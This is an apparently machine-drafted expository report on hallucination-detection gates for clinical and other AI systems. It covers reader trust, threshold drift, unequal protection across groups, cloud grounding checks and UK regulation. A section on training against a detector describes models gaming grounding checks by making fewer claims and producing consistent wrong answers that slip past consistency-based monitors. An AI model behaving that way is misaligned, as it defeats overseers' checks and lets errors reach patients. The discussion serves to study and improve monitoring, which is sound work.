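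In the study, three physicians each rated the citations on 192 questions. By majority vote, 154 of CORA's answers had support, and 11 of those were wrong. Of the 38 without support, 13 were wrong. By these figures, a gate that released only supported answers would cut the error rate from 12.5% to 7.1%, but all 11 remaining errors would come with a source that most of the physicians found convincing.

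### When false reassurance outweighs the gate

**False reassurance** is more trust in a passed answer than the gate's real error rates justify. Whether it cancels the benefit of a gate depends on the catch rate. Let e be the starting error rate and s the gate's catch rate. Suppose readers notice a share q₀ of wrong answers without a gate and a smaller share q₁ with one. The share of all answers that are wrong and that readers accept is:

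without a gate: e(1 − q₀)

with a gate: e(1 − s)(1 − q₁)

The gate makes things worse if (1 − s)(1 − q₁) is greater than 1 − q₀.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and readers notice 60% of the errors by themselves, so they accept 20 wrong answers. A gate that catches 90% of errors releases only 5, so it helps even if readers stop checking. But Lynx-8B, the detector that Chegini and colleagues tested, caught only 35% of errors when they limited false alarms to 1%. At that rate, it would release 32 wrong answers. If readers who trusted the gate noticed only 30% of those, they would accept 22, slightly more than the 20 they would accept without it.

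The calculation counts only wrong answers, so it leaves out the right ones that the gate stops. It also assumes that q₁ depends only on how attentive readers are, but q₁ could fall even among careful readers because the errors that pass a gate may be harder to spot.

### Confidence scores, links and highlights

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether confidence displays change how much people check answers. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from the older GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlights on uncertain words. Everyone could click on links or search the web before deciding.

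People checked less when they saw a score for each step. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Word highlights didn't significantly change checking, but they raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. No display improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

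Less checking may do no harm if people check the answers that are likely to be wrong. People who saw a score for each step searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the correct ones, so the scores may have directed some of their effort toward the wrong answers. But people in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers. The researchers suggest that language models are often too confident for such scores to help much.

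Source links can also reassure people without good reason. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 US adults in which adding links increased trust in AI search answers. Broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones. Colour highlights for confidence reduced trust, even when some of them marked text as high-confidence. Higher trust in the AI was also correlated with less time spent evaluating its answers. A gate that checks whether links work could therefore prevent some misplaced trust, but it would also need to check the content of the source, since readers may not.

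Readers also disagree about what a confidence score means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One user took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

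The same researchers then tested confidence and source labels on 5,151 US adults, each of whom judged one example conversation. The labels had small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured people's opinions of a chatbot, not whether they checked its answers, so it can't confirm what the interviewee said about checking.

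### Text without a flag

If a gate highlights three doubtful sentences in a note, a doctor may assume that software has verified the others. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a detector for individual passages, warns of this. A confidently wrong sentence would probably have no highlight. Shapiro and colleagues caution against using their detector, HALT, where people may take a low score as a guarantee, and they want people in safety-critical settings to review unflagged output too. Neither warning is based on an experiment with readers.

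Some experimental evidence supports such an effect, but it comes from images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on AI-generated pictures made people more susceptible to misinformation in unlabeled ones. One possible explanation is the "implied truth effect", in which people treat the absence of a warning as a sign of truth. The paper also cites an earlier study of headline labels that found no such effect, so the effect may not carry over to text.

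Other research suggests that highlights can make readers more careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance on a language model during information searches. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and the researchers propose software to find and highlight such inconsistencies. But Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting reduced over-reliance and also led people to reject more correct answers. The quality of the highlights probably matters too. *HoT* (2025) cites earlier work in which good highlights saved readers time and poor ones made them less accurate.

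None of these experiments measured whether doctors or lawyers read the unflagged part of a document less carefully. The evaluation in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) took place in a professional workflow but did not formally assess automation bias. In a simple, direct test, researchers could put the same errors into two copies of a note, highlight other sentences in one copy, and count how many of these errors doctors find in each.

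### Flags that readers ignore

People can also trust a gate too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises automation research that distinguishes over-reliance from disuse, and notes that false alarms often cause disuse. In hospitals, alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after too many false or unimportant ones.

Hallucination flags could easily cause it. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, only about half of the flags marked real errors. For the earlier example gate, only one in three did when 5% of answers were wrong.

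If a gate flags answers without blocking them, the share of wrong answers that readers investigate is s × a, where s is the share of wrong answers the gate flags and a is the share of those flags that readers investigate. A stricter threshold raises s, but the extra false alarms may lower a. The table applies this formula to 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, using the catch rates (s) that Chegini and colleagues measured for Lynx-8B. The values of a are invented.

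| False-alarm rate | Flags | Correct flags | Share investigated | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 205 | 41 | 40% | 16 |
| 1% | 28 | 18 | 90% | 16 |

Readers find the same number of errors in both cases, although the detector catches more than twice as many with the stricter setting. They investigate 82 flags in the first case and 25 in the second. A hospital could roughly estimate *a* by recording how often staff open the source behind a flag before dismissing it.

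A gate that blocks answers leaves readers no flags to overlook, but they may react to the missing answers as the clinicians in the respiratory study did.

### Whether training and experience help

These findings may not hold once people have learned to use such systems. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, 78 clinicians said they had used a clinical decision support tool before. When the AI withheld its predictions, their rate of missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, while the rate among the other 181 rose from 30% to 43%. The experienced group's treatment accuracy also recovered fully, to 61%.

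This analysis was exploratory. The study was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups, and the researchers didn't test the difference for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Their profession probably doesn't explain the result, because missed treatments rose by 11 points among all physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but age or some other difference might explain it. Of the 78 clinicians counted as experienced, 30 said they used such tools rarely or never.

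Other evidence suggests that experience and warnings help only partly. Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a warning about AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of specific false statements. Training that makes staff report more scepticism of AI may therefore not help them catch a wrong dose.

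Another option is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this makes them rely on AI less. But the dermatology physicians did decide first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer straight away, so they might have done this even more often without deciding first. The method also suits a diagnosis better than a clinical note, because a doctor who has to write her own note before reading the draft saves no time.

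## Why a threshold stops working after deployment

A hospital sets its threshold using a sample of past answers. Later its patients change, the developer replaces the model, or staff find new uses for the output, but the threshold stays the same. Any guarantee attached to the threshold covered only cases like those in the sample, so the real error rate can rise.

Such a change can do three kinds of damage. It can alter the starting error rate, or base rate. It can spoil the calibration, so that a score of 0.10 no longer means a 10% chance of error. Or it can spoil the ranking, so that wrong answers no longer tend to score higher than right ones. The table uses invented numbers to show how each kind affects 1,000 answers passing through the earlier example gate, which catches 90% of wrong answers and stops 10% of right ones.

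| | Answers stopped | Wrong among stopped | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 140 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Base rate: 200 answers are wrong instead of 50 | 260 | 69% | 2.7% |
| Calibration: all scores fall but keep their order | 49 | 61% | 2.1% |
| Ranking: scores separate right from wrong less well | 140 | 14% | 3.5% |

A hospital that only counts stopped answers would notice a higher base rate. It would also see the count drop when scores fall, but could easily mistake that for an improvement. It would see no change when the ranking fails, although that failure lets the most errors through. A new threshold can fully undo a general fall in scores, and it can compensate for a higher base rate by releasing fewer answers. If the ranking has failed, the hospital needs a new or retrained detector.

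### Different cases

Suppose the hospital opens its chatbot to a clinic for rare diseases, where the model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong instead of 50. The detector's scores are now too low, because they reflect the old base rate. If right and wrong answers each get the same spread of scores as before, the correction is:

true odds of an error = odds implied by the score × (new base odds / old base odds)

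The base odds of a wrong answer rise from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. An answer with a score of 1% now has a 4.6% chance of being wrong, so a gate with a 1% limit would release answers more than four times as risky as intended.

Harder cases can also make the ranking worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studied small models on hard science questions, where a model's most likely answer is often wrong. In those cases, taking more samples only strengthens the wrong majority, and two low-compute gates based on a few samples could not prevent this.

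The hardest change to notice is when the questions stay the same but the right answer changes. If a new guideline halves a dose, doctors ask the same questions, the model gives the old dose, and the detector gives that answer the same score as before. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which presents an alarm for AI that makes predictions from tables of data, lists this kind of change as undetectable without newly labelled cases. The same limit applies to any alarm that uses only questions and scores.

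### A different model

A new model can change how often answers are wrong. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that don't. The reasoning models' hallucination rates on long factual answers were 10 and 13 percentage points higher. Both models are now old, but the result shows that an upgrade meant to improve a model for one purpose can raise its base rate of wrong answers in another.

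Even a change of settings can make a detector rank answers less accurately. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, kept each model's weights fixed and only switched its reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two independently sampled wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Detectors that measure disagreement would therefore give more of these errors low scores. In some cases, a high answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

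After a switch to a new model, the gate might stop fewer answers because the new model contradicts itself less. Staff could conclude that the new model is better, and they may well be right, but they need labelled answers to check whether its remaining errors still get high scores.

### A different use

A new use can make the threshold wrong even if the score works as well as before. Suppose doctors review every summary, and the hospital considers a wrong statement 19 times as bad as a missing one. The cost rule sets the limit at 1/20, or 5%. The hospital then starts sending the same summaries straight to patients, who can't check them, and now considers a wrong statement 99 times as bad as a missing one. The limit should fall to 1%, but the gate still releases statements with risks of up to 5%.

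The base rate, calibration and ranking haven't changed, so an audit would show the same error rate as before. The hospital could notice the problem only by tracking who receives the summaries and how they use them.

New uses often bring new inputs too. In its chapter of the MHRA's case study report, TORTUS warns that changes in how clinicians use its note-writing software can lead the software to influence clinical decisions, which is outside its intended purpose. If clinicians begin asking for treatment plans, a threshold that the company calibrated on ordinary notes gives them little information about the errors in those plans.

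### Groups that get less protection

A single threshold can also protect some groups less than others from the first day, and a change in the mix of patients then changes the overall error rate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that abstention can widen such gaps, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They tested classifiers, not chatbots, on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text.

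In each set, the models had learned a shortcut that fails for some groups. Fluid around the lung often appears on X-rays with the chest tube that treats it, so a model may miss fluid in patients who have no tube. Those patients matter most because they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

When the model answered only the half of a set of sentence pairs it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The odds of an error fell by a factor of 1.6 in the worst group and 5.7 in the next-worst. On photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more, because the model was most often wrong about that group when it was most confident.

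Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy in training models to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention. Abstention then improved accuracy in all groups, but the method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

The same problem can occur with rare medical conditions. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied predictive AI that uses patient records and chest X-rays to identify 25 conditions in intensive care. For their main model, the average calibration error was about 2 percentage points over all patients, but 49 points among patients who had the condition. For one group of upper respiratory diseases, the errors were 0.7 and 92 points.

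Part of that contrast is unavoidable. A model that gives everyone a 10% chance of a condition that 10% of patients have is calibrated overall, but its estimate is 90 percentage points too low for every patient who has the condition. The contrast still matters for a gate, because a model that gives a sick patient a 5% chance of the condition looks confident that the patient doesn't have it, so the gate releases the wrong answer.

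Abstention lowered the main model's AUROC from 73.9% with every case included to an average of 70.5% over a range of thresholds that withheld uncertain cases. Some of this drop may come from very strict thresholds, which left few patients with the condition to test. Under abstention, the model tended to do worst on conditions with the largest calibration errors among affected patients. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUROC from 70.5% to 76.4%, but the gains for individual conditions were rarely significant, and the overall calibration error rose from 2.1 to 4.9 points.

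For language models, the best evidence on unequal protection concerns differences between languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested four older Llama and Mistral models in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*. The table gives averages for questions about capitals, some calculated from the percentage changes in the paper. The last three columns give the AUROC of a trained probe, by the language of its training examples.

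| Language of the question | Model's accuracy | Same language | English only | All five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| German | 64% | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| Hindi | 32% | 70% | 54% | 68% |
| Bengali | 28% | 71% | 56% | 71% |
| Urdu | 26% | 70% | 52% | 67% |

A detector with training examples in Urdu still ranks Urdu answers fairly well, but the same gate protects Urdu speakers far less because the model is wrong much more often in Urdu. If the gate stopped 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones in both languages, it would release 72% of English answers and 31% of Urdu answers. Of the answers released, 3% would be wrong in English and 24% in Urdu. A probe trained only on English adds a second problem, because it ranks Urdu answers little better than chance.

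Ranking held up better on some tasks than on others. On academic multiple-choice questions in Bengali, the AUROC of a probe trained with Bengali examples was around a fifth lower than in English. The researchers also machine-translated the capitals questions and judged answers by text matching, which was less accurate outside English, so labelling errors may explain part of the gap.

Two other studies found similar differences between languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) found consistently higher hallucination rates in languages with less training data, particularly Icelandic, although it used automated classifiers to count hallucinations. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) found that detection worked almost as well in French as in English, less well in Bengali and worst in Amharic.

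A hospital could set a separate threshold for each language, but that would replace unequal error rates with unequal coverage (the share of questions answered). *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that keeps every group's error rate within the same limit and warns that groups with more errors will get fewer answers. It advises monitoring both coverage and errors by group. A system that refuses to answer an Urdu speaker two times out of three may protect her from hallucinations, but it is of little use to her.

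### Training a model against its own detector

A detector becomes less reliable when its developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose two versions of a model each get 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. The detector falsely flags 2% of right answers from both, but it catches 90% of version A's errors and only 40% of version B's, because B gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked. The detector flags 64 answers from A and 39 from B, so B looks better by number of flags, even though 30 of its wrong answers pass the gate, compared with 5 of A's.

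Training can make a model's wrong answers more consistent. Suppose that five of ten sampled answers to the earlier dose question give a tenfold overdose and the rest are split between two other doses. The answers disagree enough for the gate to stop them. If the developer then trains the model to give its own most common answer, it gives the overdose more often, until all ten answers agree and the gate releases the overdose.

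*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities are much more common on harder questions. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on its own majority answers to competition mathematics problems. Agreement among its answers rose much faster than when it trained on the correct answers, but accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its maximum.

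Such training can help at first, since it also reinforces majority answers that are right. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a study in which performance improved and then collapsed. Rewarding variety is only a partial solution. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that an incentive that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but can't overturn a wrong majority.

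A model can also do well on grounding checks by writing less. One correct claim gets the same 100% precision as 50 correct claims, so a model trained for precision alone learns to make fewer claims. Chen and colleagues saw this happen. When they also rewarded detail, the model gave irrelevant answers. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration lawyer and then listed many true facts about immigration law.

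They then combined three rewards. With F correct claims out of T, the reward was:

F / (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and quality, while λ and μ set their weights. Across six test sets, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more correct facts. This is good evidence that training against a checker can reduce errors. However, the checker in the final test was a slower version of the one used in training, so some of the gain could come from errors that both versions miss.

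A more independent test comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B for retracting or correcting its own hallucinations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search counted the errors. The whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 points, 35 came from the model becoming more careful after corrections were added to its text as it wrote, 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 10 came from the model hallucinating less by itself, without making fewer claims.

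The researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. But at a fixed threshold of 0.7, the monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, so the result doesn't mean that the detector was sufficient as a gate.

Later work at Goodfire studied how training affects probes in general, though not hallucinations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that the original probe can deteriorate even when the model's behaviour improves. The information may move to a different pattern of activations, disappear from the probed layer, or remain in a form that a simple probe can't read. In most of their tests, fitting a new probe restored detection. The original probe also stayed largely reliable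 if training used its score only as a grade and did not directly adjust the activations behind it. A developer who trains against a detector should therefore refit it afterwards and keep a separate check, preferably by people, that isn't used in training.

### Safe Summarisation

NHS England tested automated monitoring on Safe Summarisation, a tool that summarises a patient's hospital notes for a clinician to accept, edit or rewrite. The results appear in the MHRA's July 2026 case study report. The tests used synthetic notes and involved no working clinicians.

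Claude 3.7 graded each section of a summary on groundedness (the share of sentences that the notes directly support), completeness, conciseness, readability and toxicity. A separate check used 49 questions from clinicians, for example whether the patient had any allergies. A language model answered each question once from the notes and once from the summary, and software scored how closely the two answers matched in meaning:

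| Score | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | Strong agreement | None |
| 0.40 to 0.7 | Partial match | Flag for review |
| Below 0.40 | Probable lost information or hallucination | Escalate to a person |

If the notes contained an answer and the summary didn't, the score was zero. The check can find omissions this way, but only if one of the 49 questions covers the missing fact.

In the first test, NHS England replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7, which wrote the summaries, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the scores before and after the change. Completeness and conciseness improved, readability got worse, and no other measure changed significantly. NHS England had expected groundedness to improve and no measure to get significantly worse, so the update did not pass by those criteria.

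The drop in readability may not matter much, because the new model put more information in each summary and the judge assessed readability for a non-clinical reader, while the main users are clinicians. NHS England concludes that the metrics can detect a model change but that people have to interpret it.

The test can also miss rare, serious errors. With n summaries from each version, the gap must exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n) to be significant at the usual 95% level. With 500 from each, that is 8.6 percentage points. If the new model put a dangerous dose in 2% of summaries, the test would probably not detect it.

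Small changes to the prompt also had measurable effects. Telling the model to write as a senior consultant made its writing more complete, and telling it to write as an administrative assistant made it more readable. A hospital should therefore test a new prompt much as it would test a new model.

NHS England then ran the same notes through the system 500 times to measure random variation. Completeness varied widely, while groundedness was 1.0 every time. The constant score could mean that the safeguards worked, as NHS England took it to, or that the judge approved every sentence it was given. NHS England acknowledges that it had not calibrated the judge.

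The most revealing test introduced a new disease halfway through a four-week period. None of the metrics registered it. NHS England gives two possible reasons: the model may have inferred enough from the context to summarise the notes properly, or the judge may not have known the disease either and so missed the model's errors. Only the second would be dangerous, but the metrics don't show which occurred. Completeness fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes. NHS England concluded that monitoring the incoming notes for unexpected content and getting fast feedback from users would work better.

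An associated project recorded "edit depth", the number of changes a user makes before accepting a summary. This measure helped detect one model change that users disliked. But edits could fall because summaries improved or because tired clinicians stopped checking them. NHS England did no severity or bias tests, so its results can't show whether the tool protects all patients equally.

### Auditing when the truth is rarely known

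Automated scores can't replace regular audits, in which reviewers repeat the blind checks of released and stopped answers described earlier. The system has to store the stopped answers so that reviewers can check them later.

For the example gate, 200 released answers contain about one error on average. If the hospital checks that many each month and investigates whenever it finds four or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the residual error rate rises to 2.7%, as in the base-rate example, the hospital has a 79% chance of noticing the rise within the first month. It can detect a failure of the ranking with fewer checks by sampling stopped answers. When the ranking fails in the example, the share of stopped answers that are wrong falls from 32% to 14%, so a sample of 50 would contain about 7 errors instead of 16.

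A random sample of 200 may include only a few answers in Urdu or about a rare disease. The hospital needs extra samples from such groups and should weight each group by its real share of all answers when it calculates an overall rate.

Sometimes even experts can't establish the truth. Eye2Gene, a predictive AI for retinal images, suggests the gene behind an inherited eye disease, but genetic tests are inconclusive in more than 40% of cases. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases have a clear result and the AI got 60 of those wrong. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on the 400 unclear cases. The 10% error rate in the clear cases is a good estimate only if the AI is wrong about as often in the unclear ones, which is doubtful if those are harder.

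The audit also shows whether to replace the threshold or the detector. If the detector still ranks wrong answers above right ones, the hospital can use the fresh labels to choose a new threshold, subject to the sample sizes described earlier. If not, the hospital should return to manual work or an earlier version until it has a better detector.

After a model update, the hospital can reuse its test questions but not its labelled answers. The old answers contain the old model's errors, and a detector that catches those may miss the new model's. Clinicians have to label the new model's answers before the hospital can measure the gate's catch rate again. The hospital should compare each version with the original as well as the previous one, because NHS England warns that many small updates can add up to a substantially different product. Ten updates that each add 0.2 percentage points would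 raise the residual error rate from 0.6% to 2.6%, even though no single increase may look alarming.

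## Who sets thresholds under current products and rules

A hospital or bank that buys a gate may be able to choose the threshold, or it may have to accept the developer's. The law rarely specifies who sets it. Rules for medical devices and high-risk AI mostly concern how well a product performs, and a developer can often comply without publishing the score at which its gate stops an answer.

Regulators also use "threshold" to mean an **acceptance threshold**, the minimum result a product must reach in a test, such as a catch rate of 90%. Many gate thresholds could meet it, so a regulator can approve the test result and leave the choice of gate threshold to the developer.

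### Grounding checks from cloud companies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google sell grounding checks that other companies can build into their products. The settings are described in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* and Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*. AWS and Google score how well the source supports an answer, so a higher threshold is stricter, unlike with the risk scores in earlier examples.

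| Product | What the customer sets | Default | What the check returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Minimum scores for grounding and relevance, from 0 to 0.99 | None, the customer has to enter a number | A block message, or scores only |
| Microsoft Azure | Subject area, task and mode | General subject area, summaries | Grounded or ungrounded |
| Google Cloud | Minimum confidence for citing a source, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | A support score and citations |

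None of the three pages gives a catch rate or a false-alarm rate for any setting. A customer who wants to know how many errors pass has to label a sample of its own answers.

AWS leaves the most control over the threshold to the customer. Its programming reference page, *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, lists the threshold as a required field. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversation and reasoning. *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* advises that a customer-facing financial product may need a high threshold, warns that this will block more answers, and uses 0.85 in its example.

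The same threshold can also give different results within Bedrock, which has two versions of the check, called Classic and Standard. Classic lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, while Standard is designed to handle reasoning. In the earlier example, where diabetes is inferred from metformin and blood sugar monitoring, Classic might score the answer 0.6 and Standard 0.8 (these scores are invented). A threshold of 0.7 would then block the answer in Classic and release it in Standard. AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds when they switch versions, but a customer can switch by accident, because a settings update that leaves out the version resets it to Classic.

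Microsoft decides how much support a passage needs. Customers can choose a medical setting, which adjusts the check's sensitivity, but they can't choose by how much. Microsoft's reference page for a preview version lists the general setting as the default, so a hospital that leaves the field blank doesn't get the medical one. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the check also returns the share of the text that is ungrounded. A customer could limit unsupported text by blocking every answer above 10%, but a dangerous error could still get through, because one wrong dose in a 200-word summary might be 2% of the text.

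An optional Microsoft feature, still in preview, rewrites ungrounded text. In one of the company's examples, an answer gives an interest rate of 5%, but the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected answer, "The interest rate is 4.5%", omits the date, so a reader may take an old rate for the current one.

Google's threshold controls which sources the check cites. A separate support score roughly equals the share of claims that the source supports. One of Google's example answers correctly names the director of *Titanic* but wrongly includes Brad Pitt in the cast, and it scores 0.54. By the same logic, an answer with 19 supported sentences and one invented dose would score about 0.95, the same as one of Google's fully supported examples. To catch the invented dose, a customer has to turn on the separate scores for each claim and set a threshold for those.

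The companies' terms put most of the responsibility on customers. AWS's service terms state that its AI services, including Bedrock, are not medical devices and are not intended to be used by themselves for clinical decisions. Customers are responsible for any liability that results from clinical use. AWS promises to defend customers of some of its generative AI services against lawsuits over the services' output, but only for intellectual property claims, so the promise wouldn't cover a lawsuit over a patient harmed by an invented dose.

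Microsoft's *Transparency Note* states that no single accuracy estimate applies to every use, and advises customers to test on their own data and keep human reviewers. It was written for filters that detect harmful content such as hate speech, which Microsoft sells in the same package as the grounding check. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, published in 2023 and since replaced, warned that such products were not designed to meet a customer's legal or regulatory obligations.

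### Products that fix the threshold

A hospital that buys a finished product usually has fewer settings to choose from. In TORTUS's note-writing software, customers can choose what The Shell does with a statement it has flagged. Khalil describes three modes:

- Simple mode deletes the statement.
- Dynamic mode tries to edit it, but only up to a fixed number of statements per note, to save time.
- Complete mode uses the most elaborate corrections and takes longer.

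Khalil doesn't mention any setting for how much support a statement needs. The hospital therefore chooses the action, and TORTUS chooses the threshold.

Khalil says all three modes are equally safe, but also acknowledges that simple mode may lose clinical context. Both can be true only if safety means the absence of unsupported statements. Simple mode removes any true statement that the gate wrongly flags, while the other modes might keep it but could introduce a new error. Khalil doesn't report results for each mode, so a hospital can't compare these risks. Khalil suggests simple mode for busy urgent care, where staff may also have the least time to notice that information is missing.

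A fixed threshold simplifies safety testing because the developer's test results apply to the threshold every hospital uses, though not necessarily to each hospital's patients. If hospitals choose their own thresholds, each needs its own test.

### Device rules and safety standards in the UK

Device law puts the main duties on the manufacturer, who has to define the product's intended purpose, show that its benefits outweigh the remaining risks, and monitor it in use. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a law firm's guide for suppliers, adds that manufacturers have to register with the MHRA and report serious incidents to it. Makers of most low-risk devices can assess their own products, but higher-risk devices need a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA has designated.

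If a gate is part of such a device, the manufacturer chooses the threshold as part of the design. An approved body can ask for the evidence behind it, but the law doesn't set a maximum hallucination rate or require the manufacturer to tell hospitals what the threshold is.

England also has two clinical safety standards for health software, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the product. Both organisations have to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. For each hazard, they estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, list the controls that reduce the risk, and explain in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable.

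Suppose a hospital uses a gate on discharge summaries, and the manufacturer lists the gate as a control for the hazard of a wrong dose. To justify a lower likelihood of harm, the manufacturer needs evidence of how many wrong doses the gate catches. The hospital then has to consider its own circumstances, such as whether a pharmacist reads the summary before the patient goes home, and any hazards the gate creates, such as a deleted allergy. If the hospital builds the tool itself on a cloud grounding check, it has to meet both standards.

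These standards come closest to making someone justify a threshold used in an English hospital. They require a safety case, which is a written argument about the remaining risk, and a careful safety officer would want it to include the threshold. But neither standard requires the threshold to be stated, and the people who approve the safety case work for the manufacturer or the hospital.

### The July 2026 guidance on AI scribes

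On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on when ambient voice technology, or AI scribes, counts as a medical device. Under the current rules, products intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes "for a clinician to review" are not medical devices (quoted in HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies*, 2026). The MHRA recommends that users of these products carefully consider what they need for safe deployment.

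The guidance is the regulator's official reading of existing law. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* covers England, Wales and Scotland and says its examples are illustrative. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, an analysis by another law firm, says Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules instead. NHS England and the MHRA told hospital trusts about the guidance the same day in a joint letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

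Bristows reports that NHS England has stopped giving its own account of the medical device rules. Its revised guidance on AI scribes covers only England and doesn't determine which products are medical devices, according to MedDeviceGuide's *MHRA ambient voice technology AVT AI scribe medical device qualification guide*.

If a scribe falls outside the device rules, no approved body examines its gate, so the manufacturer's and hospital's safety cases are the main formal checks on the threshold. The Royal College of Physicians objected that responsibility would fall on individual clinicians and trusts. It also warned that similar products could face different rules because of how their makers market them. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* argue that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

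Relying on the clinician's review is harder to defend when a gate deletes text silently, because the review doesn't cover the deletions. In its sandbox programme report, the MHRA also warns that users may check less as they get used to an accurate system, so human oversight may not work as a "fixed" safety control.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes entering incorrect drugs and diagnoses in patients' records. Stanciuc also reports that none of the 27 scribes in use is regulated as a medical device, which is hard to reconcile with other accounts. TORTUS wrote in June about operating as a Class IIa device, a class that needs outside certification, and Bird & Bird advise that suppliers generally need device registration to join the NHS's supplier registry. A hospital therefore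 has to check the status of the exact product and version it is buying.

### Acceptance thresholds in British change plans

A predetermined change control plan is an advance agreement on how a manufacturer may update a device. It describes the planned changes, the tests for each one and the acceptable results. For a gate, it could let the manufacturer install a new model and recalibrate the threshold, as long as the catch rate stays above 90% and the false-alarm rate stays below 10%.

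The MHRA concludes from its sandbox that acceptance thresholds should be both clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. Thresholds often meet only one of these conditions. Under the test that NHS England used for Safe Summarisation, a gap of 0.6 percentage points between two versions would be statistically significant with 100,000 summaries from each, even if the gap concerned only readability. A limit of one dangerous dose in 1,000 summaries is clinically meaningful, but the manufacturer would need about 3,000 summaries with no dangerous doses to show that it met the limit.

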